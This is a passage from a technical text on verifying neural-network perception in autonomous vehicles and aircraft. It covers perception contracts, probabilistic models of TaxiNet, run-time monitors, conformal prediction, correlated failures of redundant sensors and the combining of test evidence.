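The 10% contract is stricter than necessary. The car stops in time even if perception is badly wrong at every distance, as long as one report of 117 metres or less arrives before the car is within 92.1 metres. A sensor is safe if and only if it meets this condition, which is called the *weakest assumption*.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute weakest assumptions automatically for finite-state systems. They first check that the controller is safe with perfect perception, which exposes faults unrelated to the network. Then they work backwards from the accident states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead there. The assumption permits all other sequences. Because it depends only on the controller and the vehicle, it remains valid when engineers retrain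 the network, but they must test the new network against it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a real camera and network satisfy the assumption. They suggest using the assumption as a requirement for training and tests, or as a run-time monitor. A monitor usually has no access to the true state, so they also derive a version that refers only to the estimates. This version is stricter and may reject harmless sequences.

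### Fitting a contract to data

Engineers can also start from the errors a network makes. A loose bound on those errors is easy for the network to meet, but it may allow errors that no controller can handle safely. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, look for a bound that the network can meet and that is tight enough for safe control. One of their systems guides a simulated aircraft down to a runway from 2,300 metres away. They use sampled images to set a permitted error for each true position of the aircraft, then check whether every landing within that error is safe. If not, they narrow the range of lighting conditions and try again, until they prove the landings safe or find a counterexample. The method can reveal conditions, such as a low sun, in which landing may be unsafe.

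The statistical part is weaker. If a share p̂ of n sampled images meets the contract, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

true share ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

At 95% confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 images, but a margin of eight in a million requires 23 billion. The 3/p rule needs far fewer images when violations are rare. The inequality also applies only to a contract chosen before the sample was drawn, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same sample. Testing the contract on fresh images would fix this. A larger problem is that the safety proof assumes every estimate meets the contract. If 99% do, an approach with 1,000 images would contain about ten violations, and the proof does not cover what happens after a violation.

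### TaxiNet

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, similarly criticise contracts in general for giving no measure of how safe a system is when perception does not meet them. The alternative is to calculate an accident probability from the network's measured error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees.

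Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted positions into five classes (centre, two on the left, two on the right) and headings into three. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one class with another. These are the results for heading.

| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
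| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table and a similar one for position replace the camera and the network in the analysis. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. At each step the model draws an estimated position and heading from the tables, the controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to its next state. For example, an aircraft facing straight ahead has a 30.4% chance of seeming to point left, and the controller then usually turns it right unnecessarily. The model's size does not depend on the number of weights in the network.

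PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees. Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check for patterns in the network's internal signals that had accompanied large errors on other images. If the check rejects an image, the system takes a new one, and it stops after ten rejections in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the error probabilities as curves. The last three rows below are recalculated from their published model, for an aircraft that starts on the line and faces straight ahead.

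| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 100% | 82.1% |
| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Correct position class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Turned too far within two moves | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Off the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Either error within 29 moves | about 47% | about 27% |

A modest gain in accuracy more than halves the early error probabilities, because the check removes many of the mistakes that make the controller turn the wrong way. Even so, no airport would accept an aircraft with a 27% chance of an error in 29 moves. The model has only three steering commands and five positions, so the figures are weak evidence about Boeing's real system. But they do show that nobody could have judged whether the system was safe from the accuracy scores alone.

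The model also assumes that errors in successive images are independent once the state is known. On this assumption, the check rejects ten images in a row only about three times in 100 million, but a dirty lens could make it reject every image. Persistent errors, for instance from glare, could also make the true accident probability much higher than the calculated one. The tables also come from a limited sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the results, but within two hours their software could handle only three moves.

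The average over all images can hide large differences between conditions. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet estimated the heading class correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. They therefore build a separate table for each condition, link the resulting models in sequence, and give a rule that bounds the error probability for any order of bright and dark stretches. This captures one source of persistent errors, but only for conditions that someone has anticipated and collected images for.

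### Conservative perception models

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) allows for two further kinds of error in such tables. A measured detection rate differs from the true one by chance, and the true rate varies within each class of states. For example, a detector may do worse at 55 metres than at 50, even if the table treats all distances in that range alike.

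One method replaces each detection probability with an interval. It divides the distance to an obstacle into bins and calculates an exact binomial confidence interval for the detection rate in each. With 40 bins, it would set each interval at 99.875% to have 95% confidence in all of them at once. It then fits a smooth curve to all the data and widens each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin. Wider bins contain more data, which narrows their confidence intervals, but the curve changes more within them, so the intervals need more widening. The model checker PRISM then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of safety consistent with these intervals.

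Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability of safety lies in this range with the chosen confidence, if the curve captures how much the detection rate varies within a bin. They tested the method in the CARLA simulator on an emergency brake that uses the YOLO11 object detector to recognise a red Toyota Prius. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs that started from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, so its true probability of avoiding a crash was about 34%. Their range contained this value for every bin width they tried, whereas the range from an earlier method, which used the measured rates without confidence intervals, never contained it.

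The test is good because it compares a prediction with actual crashes. But the 181,000 images behind the prediction came from 500 drives, about 360 images each, and a binomial interval treats the images as independent. The images also show one model of car in one simulator. The same comparison with real recordings, many kinds of vehicle and a brake that rarely fails would be much more informative for a safety case.

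### When conditions change

A model built at one airport may not fit another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines the interval method with a check against new data. The original data support a guarantee that, with confidence 1 − α, the system is safe in at least a fraction 1 − β of runs. The confidence level accounts for chance variation in the collected data, and the fraction accounts for chance variation in operation.

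Bayesian inference estimates the error rates in the new environment. It starts by treating all possible error rates in each state as equally likely, then updates on the new data. The updated distribution gives the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. If this probability is 1 − γ for the model as a whole, the old safety figure applies to the new environment with confidence 1 − γ. Wider intervals make the new environment more likely to fit, but they lower the safety figure.

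In one experiment by Peper and colleagues, a simulated agent had to reach a point that it could locate only with some error. The old model guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs. Under unchanged conditions, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence that new data fitted the model was between 0.65 and 0.78. When the researchers added a constant error of 2.45 units or more to the agent's estimates, success fell to 50.5% or less and the confidence fell to zero. The guarantee then no longer applies, and engineers have to build a new model from the new data. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether these still fitted the model, but gradual changes are probably the most common in practice.

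The reported confidence is the median over all states, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But the theorem requires the error rates in all states to fit at once. If each of the 576 states fitted independently with probability 0.78, the probability that they all fitted would be about 10⁻⁶². The median is useful for detecting large shifts, but it can't serve as the confidence in the theorem. A method that checked only the states that matter for safety might give a usable figure, and Peper and colleagues suggest work in this direction.

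### Assumptions that authors leave out

Most published safety proofs do not state a contract between perception and control. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. Safety was the most common guarantee, but sensing and perception together made up only 8.5% of the assumption labels, compared with 53.8% for models. Assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees.

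The survey cites a proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay as an example of good practice. The proof holds if at most a fixed number of measurements are missing in any window of a given length, and an engineer can test whether a camera stays within that limit. The survey recommends that authors state such limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and report how their guarantee changes as the limits vary.

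The 8.5% figure may be too low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms probably favoured papers on modelling, and that they may have counted some assumptions about perception under their broad label for abstractions. Authors may also have omitted assumptions to save space. Whatever the reason for an omission, someone assessing a safety case cannot check an assumption that was never written down.

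### From states to images

The main objection to contracts is that they describe states, while a network receives images. One position on a taxiway can produce countless images, depending on the light, the weather and the wear on the paint. So a contract that covers "all images from this position" depends on a map from states to images that nobody has specified. On this view, the contract only replaces the problem of specifying the network's behavior with that of specifying which images the camera can produce.

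Simulators supply such a map, and the landing and braking studies both used one, so their results apply to simulated images. Engineers can write the map down for simple scenes, but a wet taxiway at dusk is much harder to describe. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a picture into objects, bounds how each object's pixels change as it moves, and reassembles the picture, for textbook tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

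A generative model can learn the map by training on photographs, but someone must then prove that the model produces every image that matters. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an earlier analysis using a generative model lacked this proof. Peper and colleagues say it is an open question whether newer methods that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs produce every such image.

Engineers can also do without the map and measure the error on real images. Testing a contract this way is easier than ordinary perception testing because the state is often a few numbers, which instruments can record and engineers can cover systematically. Lighting and weather still vary too widely to cover this way, so the claim needs a representative sample of them. For TaxiNet, a fleet of aircraft could record their true positions by precise satellite navigation at many airports over a year. Researchers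 could then check how often the network breaks its contract over whole journeys, and whether the rate at some airports predicts the rate at others.

For scenes too complex to describe with a few numbers, such as a busy street, Zheng and colleagues propose a symbolic description as the interface, for example a list of objects with their positions, speeds and relations. The contract would specify each entry's units, uncertainty and period of validity, and the conditions under which it is reliable. Perception could also report "unknown", which would let the controller slow down instead of acting on a guess. Engineers can then state and check safety rules in terms of pedestrians and lanes instead of pixels.

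Zheng and colleagues concede that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments. If the network misses a pedestrian, its list of detected objects has no entry to mark as uncertain, and a proof about the listed objects does not cover that person. The contract therefore has to limit missed objects as well as errors about listed ones, and testing that limit requires a record of everyone who was present.

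## Run-time monitors and redundant sensors

A contract gives no protection to a pedestrian whom the network never reports. Engineers therefore add something that might notice the error. It can be a run-time monitor, which checks the perception component during operation and triggers a safe reaction, or it can be more sensors looking at the same scene. Either one helps only if it works on the occasions when the detector fails. If D means that the detector misses a vehicle and B that the backup fails too, then

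P(D and B) = P(D) × P(B | D)

Testers usually measure P(B), the backup's average failure rate. This equals P(B | D), the backup's failure rate when the other device has failed, only if the two failures are independent. They may not be, because whatever hides a vehicle from one device may also hide it from the other.

### Sensor, monitor and recovery action

The monitor part of the Adelard template divides the claim about a protected sensor into claims about the sensor, the monitor and a recovery action, with a side claim that together they have the required property. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of monitor. Environment monitors check whether the network can cope with the present conditions, health monitors look for signs of trouble inside the network, and behaviour monitors compare inputs and outputs with fixed limits. A photocell that keeps a drone on the ground in bad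 light is an environment monitor. A program that raises an alert when a car jumps 20 metres between two frames is a behaviour monitor, but it would not detect a missed vehicle, because an empty road is a plausible output.

The recovery action might be to slow down, switch to other sensors or stop. If every sensor fails, the car needs an "eyes closed" strategy, such as braking gently to a halt. On a motorway this is itself dangerous, since other vehicles have to detect the stopped car.

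Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the monitor in their example so that engineers can verify the monitor by conventional means. The drawback is that a monitor simpler than the main channel can detect only some of that channel's errors, as *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out. The monitor in that paper checks for critical errors in position and speed, such as a speed error of about 3 metres per second, which is the typical difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian.

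Adding a monitor shifts the leaf claim to how often the monitor catches the detector's misses. Suppose the motorway detector misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000. To bring the combined rate down to eight in a million, the monitor may overlook at most eight in 1,000 of these misses. By the 3/p rule, engineers need to see it catch 375 misses in a row. In ordinary traffic the detector produces one miss per 1,000 encounters, so collecting 375 takes 375,000 encounters, as many as it would take to show the same rate for a detector with no monitor. The monitor reduces the testing needed only if engineers can provoke misses that resemble the natural ones, or can show that the two devices fail independently.

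A safety case that relies on a run-time monitor needs a separate claim about the monitor's false-alarm rate. A monitor that checks ten frames a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 will raise an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each alarm makes the car brake hard, the monitor may cause more collisions than it prevents.

### Monitors of weather and light

The program with which Salvi and colleagues grouped road images by their conditions also serves as an environment monitor that engineers can read. It arranges similar conditions around typical examples and learns a rule for each group from the detector's past errors. If o is the list of present conditions and p a typical example, the degree to which o belongs to the group is

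μ = 1 / (1 + |o − p|² / σ²)

where σ describes how widely the group is spread. During a drive the monitor uses the rules to predict whether the detector is likely to fail. Engineers can update it when they retrain the detector. But it works from conditions alone, so it has no means of detecting that the network has overlooked an odd-looking lorry on a clear day.

Rules of this kind still need review by someone who understands the sensor. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a Bayesian network (a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached) that uses measurements of rain, fog and light to estimate how far a parking system's object detector can currently be trusted. The paper also refines the limits of the operating domain with rules learned from simulated drives. One rule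 permits driving at more than 57 km/h in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres, while another forbids it in the same conditions when visibility is better than that. This is presumably an accident of the simulated data, and an assessor could find it only because the rules are readable.

### Confidence scores and calibration

The cheapest signal for a monitor is the confidence score that the network already attaches to each output. A network is *calibrated* if a share s of the outputs with score s is correct:

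P(correct | score = s) = s

Many networks are overconfident. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that confidence scores cannot be used unadjusted to detect failures, because a network can give a wrong answer a high score.

Engineers can correct much of this with temperature scaling. A detector typically calculates a number z for each box and converts it into the score 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Temperature scaling divides z by a constant before this conversion. Engineers choose the constant so that the scores match the share of correct boxes on labelled images kept out of training. With a constant of 2, the score of a box with z = 4 drops from 0.98 to 0.88.

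The ranking of the boxes by score stays the same, however, so a monitor that discards boxes below a cut-off gets no better at separating correct boxes from wrong ones. A detector that scores every box at 0.9 and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding the wrong tenth. Calibration is also an average, so boxes with a score of 0.9 could be right 95% of the time by day and 45% at night, and still be right 90% of the time overall if a tenth of them come from the night. A vehicle that the detector misses gets no box and therefore has no score.

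Bloomfield and colleagues describe two alternatives. In one, the network learns to output a confidence value c along with its prediction ŷ. Training measures the error of the mixture c·ŷ + (1 − c)·y, where y is the right answer, so the network can reduce its error on hard images by lowering c. A separate penalty stops it from lowering c on every image. Because c is not a probability, engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing and repeat this after each retraining.

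The other, *attribution-based confidence*, is a health monitor. It varies the parts of the image that most influence the output and counts how often the answer stays the same. If 97 of 100 variations give the same answer, the confidence is 0.97. But a network trained without images of a lorry on its side may miss one in all 100 variations, and Bloomfield and colleagues advise combining this check with others.

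The results for TaxiNet, the taxiway network, imply that its run-time health monitor rejected only about a third of the images whose heading class the network got wrong, and about 11% of those it got right.

### Conformal prediction

Besides enlarging a runway detector's boxes, conformal prediction can turn a network's other outputs into ranges or sets of possible answers. It works as follows for a network that estimates the distance to a stopped vehicle:

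1. Engineers finish training the network and choose the share α of cases in which the range may be wrong, say 1%.
2. They run it on n labelled calibration images that played no part in training, and record for each how many metres too high the estimate was. This is the nonconformity score.
3. They sort the scores and pick the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images, k is 990. Call this score q.
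4. For each new image, the car subtracts q from the estimate and treats the result as the shortest distance at which the vehicle may be.

If q is 7 metres and the network reports 100 metres, the car uses 93. For a classifier, the nonconformity score can be one minus the network's score for the right class. The output is the set of all classes whose nonconformity score would be at most q if they were the right one. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the set contains both "vehicle" and "shadow".

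If the new image is of the same kind as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when all are sorted together, so the chance that it is among the lowest 990 is at least 99%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is, although a bad network gives ranges too wide to be useful.

A conformal guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the 1,000 scores would be just as likely in any other order. Independent draws from the same operational profile satisfy this assumption. It fails if the calibration images are from summer and the new one is from winter. It also fails if the calibration images all come from a single drive and the new one comes from tomorrow's drive, because frames from the same drive resemble one another more than they resemble the new frame. The guarantee therefore depends on a separate claim that the calibration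 data represent the conditions of use.

Even with perfectly representative data, the guarantee holds only on average. If 1% of the images come from the night, a method that covers every daytime image and no night image has a coverage of

0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%

and keeps its promise, although a car that relied on it would have no protection after dark. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night, which restores 99% in each. But each group needs its own images, at least 1/α − 1 of them, or position k lies beyond the end of the list. That is only 99 images at 99% coverage, but 124,999 for an error rate of eight in a million. Night also divides further into wet and dry, lit and unlit. Statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions, unless it gives ranges too wide to be of use.

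The 99% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 images, about one set in fifteen gives a q that leaves more than 1.5% of new cases uncovered. Engineers can allow for this with a slightly larger q. After retraining, they can reuse the calibration images by computing new scores for the new network, as long as nobody has trained on those images, so the method is easier to keep up to date than most. The method only widens boxes that the detector has drawn, so it doesn't help when the detector misses an object entirely.

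### Inputs unlike the training data

Many monitors try to recognise images that differ from those in training, a task called out-of-distribution detection. A common method takes the network's internal signals for an image, a list of numbers z, and measures how far they lie from the training average m:

distance² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

The matrix S describes how the signals usually vary, so a deviation adds more to the distance in a direction where training images hardly differ. The monitor raises an alarm if the distance exceeds that of, say, 99% of familiar images.

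*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for European cars to illustrate several things that "unlike the training data" can mean. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. A third sign may be common in the data and still give wrong results because the model did not learn it under the training settings that gave the best overall score, and measuring distance from the training data does not help in that case.

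Ferreira and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches, because unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones can be dangerous.

| | Encounters | Detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99,000 | 80 |
| Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 20 |

The detector is about 25 times as likely to miss an unfamiliar vehicle as a familiar one. Yet a monitor that perfectly recognised unfamiliar encounters would catch only 20 of the 100 misses and raise 980 needless alarms. SMIRK's anomaly check raised needless alarms of this kind about the construction worker.

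There are limits that better engineering cannot remove. Let d be the distance between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images, on the scale from 0 to 1 introduced for operational profiles. For any monitor that judges single images,

false alarm rate on familiar images + miss rate on unfamiliar ones ≥ 1 − d

If images from light mist and clear air overlap so much that d is 0.6, a monitor with 1% false alarms must miss at least 39% of the misty images. For conditions nobody has recorded, d is unknown. Every useful monitor accepts some images, and it will always miss a new kind of object that produces images like those. Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in several general settings no learning method can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, though they also found conditions under which one can. A leaf claim that "the monitor detects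 unfamiliar inputs" therefore can't be closed as it stands. Engineers have to name the kinds of input, such as fog with visibility below 100 metres, and measure how often the monitor misses each kind.

### Tesla's warnings in reduced visibility

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), is examining a monitor of this sort on a large scale. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras to steer, accelerate and brake while a human driver supervises. Its degradation detection is supposed to detect when the cameras no longer provide a good enough view and warn the driver, whose intervention is the recovery action.

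In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of whether this detection fails when visibility is poor. In 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a later stage of investigation that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The opening document reports nine crashes, in which one person died. When NHTSA asked Tesla for more information on 2 July 2026, it still described the matter as a potential failure to alert the driver in time to respond, and had not concluded that the system was defective.

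The case shows how the detector and monitor could fail together. If the monitor relies on camera images to detect when the cameras are impaired, glare that hides a vehicle may also hide the evidence that anything is missing. A correct alarm may also come too late, so a claim about the monitor has to account for the time the driver needs to respond.

Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how often visibility fell below the limit and how often the warning came in time, and nine crashes do not provide either number. A manufacturer could estimate both by fitting some cars with an independent visibility sensor and comparing its readings with the warnings.

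### Two cameras that miss 15% each

A second sensor can take the place of the monitor. In an example claim from Bloomfield and colleagues, two cameras use different detection algorithms, each with a recall of 0.85, and the probability that both miss a vehicle is 2%. This is 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, rounded down. The calculation requires the two cameras' misses to be independent, for which the example cites an analysis of test results.

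Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula. If two detectors each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, the two cameras both miss 0.0225 + 0.3 × 0.1275 = 6.1% of vehicles. When one camera misses a vehicle, the other misses it 40% of the time instead of 15%.

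Correlation between detectors' failures reduces the benefit of a second detector more when failures are rare. If two detectors each miss one vehicle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle once per million vehicles. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to about 300 per million, and even a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 11. When misses are rare, correlation accounts for most of the joint misses, so a second detector reduces the failure rate by a factor of at most about 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that even a correlation as low as 0.01, which they consider rare in nature, would limit the reduction in test data to a factor of 100, however good the detectors are.

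Engineers would also have to show that the correlation is that low. If the two detectors were independent, each would need only about 1,300 encounters without a miss to support a limit of eight in a million. But by the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues, showing that the correlation is low enough takes several hundred thousand encounters, about as many as testing the pair directly.

In experiments on small, standard image collections, two networks that classified handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Giving them different architectures made no difference, while training them on separate data lowered the correlation to 0.58. Training them to make different errors brought it below 0.3 but reduced their average accuracy from 91% to 72%. Giving networks different inputs helped more. Five networks that saw the same three-dimensional digit from different angles had an average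 correlation of about 0.24, but even that would reduce the data needed by at most a factor of ten.

More troubling, the networks made the same errors on the letters they were most certain about. In the most certain eighth of the images, the correlation between their errors was 1.0, so when one network was wrong, the other was too. In the least certain eighth, it was about 0.25 for networks trained on separate data. Some of the shared errors may be wrong labels, which make every good network appear to fail at once. If the rest are real, comparing two networks would reveal the answers they are unsure of but miss their confident mistakes.

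### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago, when they hoped that several teams writing the same program would make independent mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, and each version ran on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent.

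Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, and p its average over all inputs. Then

P(two versions both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The rate of joint failures exceeds p² unless every input is equally hard. Differences in difficulty alone can produce the figures for the two cameras. Suppose that each camera misses 5% of vehicles in four fifths of encounters and 55% in the remaining fifth, when the sun is low. Each then misses 15% overall, and both miss the same vehicle 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.55² = 6.25% of the time, even though they fail independently within each condition.

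Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. In the extended model, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. That possibility is the best theoretical argument for combining a camera with a lidar and a radar. Darkness affects a camera but hardly affects a lidar, which emits its own light.

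*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relied on this idea in proposing that at least two independent subsystems detect every object, partly because each subsystem is then easier to validate. But different sensors can fail from the same cause. Heavy spray, for example, can impair a camera and a lidar together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift one sensor's data relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally.

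### BMW's two-out-of-three vote

Berk (2018) uses the term "approval trap" for the unfeasible amount of testing needed to show that a whole automated car is safe, and proposes requirements for the individual sensors to avoid this. BMW has since made an argument of this kind for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning behind the system's approval, using simplified examples with numbers that are not meant to be realistic.

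In one example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. A single sensor can therefore neither cause a collision by a miss nor cause needless braking by a false alarm. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss is

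p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the vote reduces the testing needed by a factor of 100. These estimates are averages. With 95% upper limits for each sensor instead, the factor falls to roughly 50.

The benefit comes almost entirely from assuming independence. With the same three failure probabilities and the worst possible dependence, at least two sensors would miss in 3 of 1,002 encounters, about 270 times as often as under independence. Three misses in 1,000 encounters are too few to tell which case holds.

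In an example closer to the motorway detector, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. From the frequency of this scenario and the permitted risk of injury, Werling and colleagues derive a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the probability that the automated car fails to react. Testing this directly would take two million trials. If the sensors fail independently, about 2,450 re-enactments on a test track with no miss by any sensor would be enough, which is 800 times fewer.

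Their illustration has 1,000 re-enactments, again with 0, 1 and 2 misses. The printed failure probabilities are about 10⁻⁴ but should be about 10⁻³. With the printed figures, the vote would fail with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and meet the limit. With the correct ones, the probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22 times the limit.

Now suppose that an unlisted condition occurs in one encounter out of 10,000 and makes each sensor miss half the time. At least two sensors then miss in half of these encounters, which adds 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the limit, to the vote's failure probability. A random sample of 2,450 re-enactments would have a 78% chance of not including the condition.

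Werling and colleagues recognise that a claim of independence between sensor failures needs support. In BMW's example, each sensor has separate processing, with networks trained on separate data. They estimate performance within each scenario so that the scenario is no longer a hidden common cause. They then vary factors such as rain, speed and the angle of the stopped vehicle on a test track, and include those that affect several sensors in a Bayesian network. They recommend keeping even a weak factor if it affects more than one sensor. Conditioning on these shared factors is the right use of the Eckhardt and Lee model, because failures that are dependent overall may be independent once the condition is known.

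The method works best for influences on ordinary performance, such as how far away a sensor detects a vehicle, because every test run provides a measurement. Complete misses are too rare to measure this way, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate the dependence between failures from so few events. They also note that radar and lidar both sometimes have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background. If both miss a stopped vehicle, the vote overrules a camera that detects it.

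Voting among the sensors can justify much less testing of each one, but only after someone has shown that joint failures are rare enough to meet the original limit. This is easier to show for BMW's system, which is restricted to slow traffic jams, than for a car at 100 km/h, because fewer conditions can occur.

There appear to be no published measurements of how often camera, lidar and radar miss the same object on real roads, and such measurements would be more useful here than another detection method. A fleet cannot obtain them by comparing its sensors with one another, because an object that all three miss does not appear in the logs. Researchers would need an independent record of which objects were present, from roadside sensors or staged encounters, and should concentrate on conditions in which one sensor is already known to fail. Each such failure gives direct evidence about P(B |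 D), the factor on which both monitors and redundant sensors depend.

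## Combining unlike evidence and keeping the claim current

The team behind the motorway detector might support its leaf claim with recall on a test set, robustness proofs for some of the test images, an audit of the labels and a log of failures on the road. Recall is the share of vehicles detected, each proof covers small changes to one image, the audit gives the share of labels that are wrong, and the log gives failures per hour. These results have no common unit, so the team can't add them up. An assessor has to judge whether together they justify the claim, and must do so again whenever the company retrains the network.

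### A failure rate and confidence in it

If an assessor is 90% confident that a detector misses at most eight in a million encounters, the miss rate describes the detector and the 90% describes how strongly the assessor believes the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If it was sunny on 19 of every 20 days for which the forecaster predicted sun, the 95% describes the accuracy of those forecasts rather than the weather.

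When failures are rare, doubt about an estimated failure rate can add more to the chance of failure than the estimated rate itself. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the detector misses eight vehicles in a million, and thinks it otherwise misses one in 1,000. The assessor's probability of a miss in the next encounter is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 107 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

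### Subjective logic

Subjective logic is a method of calculating with both numbers. It describes an opinion about a claim by belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r passes and s failures in a test,

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

where W is usually 2. One failure in 200 tests gives an uncertainty of about 0.01, and 200 failures in 40,000 give 0.00005, although the failure rate is the same. The expected pass rate is b + a × u, where the base rate a, usually one half, is the share of the uncertainty that counts as success. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution over the true pass rate, from which engineers can calculate confidence limits.

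*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) uses trust discounting to combine a test result with evidence about the test. Trust discounting multiplies the result's belief and disbelief by t, the belief that the result can be trusted, and assigns the remainder to uncertainty.

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) gives a worked example. A network passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, against a required recall of 98%. A check finds 997 of 1,000 labels correct, and the data supplier asserts that the data are 99.5% representative. The published adjusted recall is 98.76%, with a lower confidence bound below 98%. The paper's formulas reproduce the 98.76% if the supplier's figure is entered as a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01. The other figures in the table are recalculated on that basis.

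| Evidence included | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower 95% limit | Equivalent number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% | 40,000 |
| Test and label check | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.4% | 395 |
| Test, label check and supplier's assertion | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.9% | 131 |

### What justifies each discount

The discounts in the last column are severe. The label check alone reduces 40,000 tests to the equivalent of 395, and even an unlimited number of tests would count as no more than about 400. Yet if three labels in 1,000 are wrong, the other 997 are still informative. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the true miss rate exceeds the measured one by at most e.

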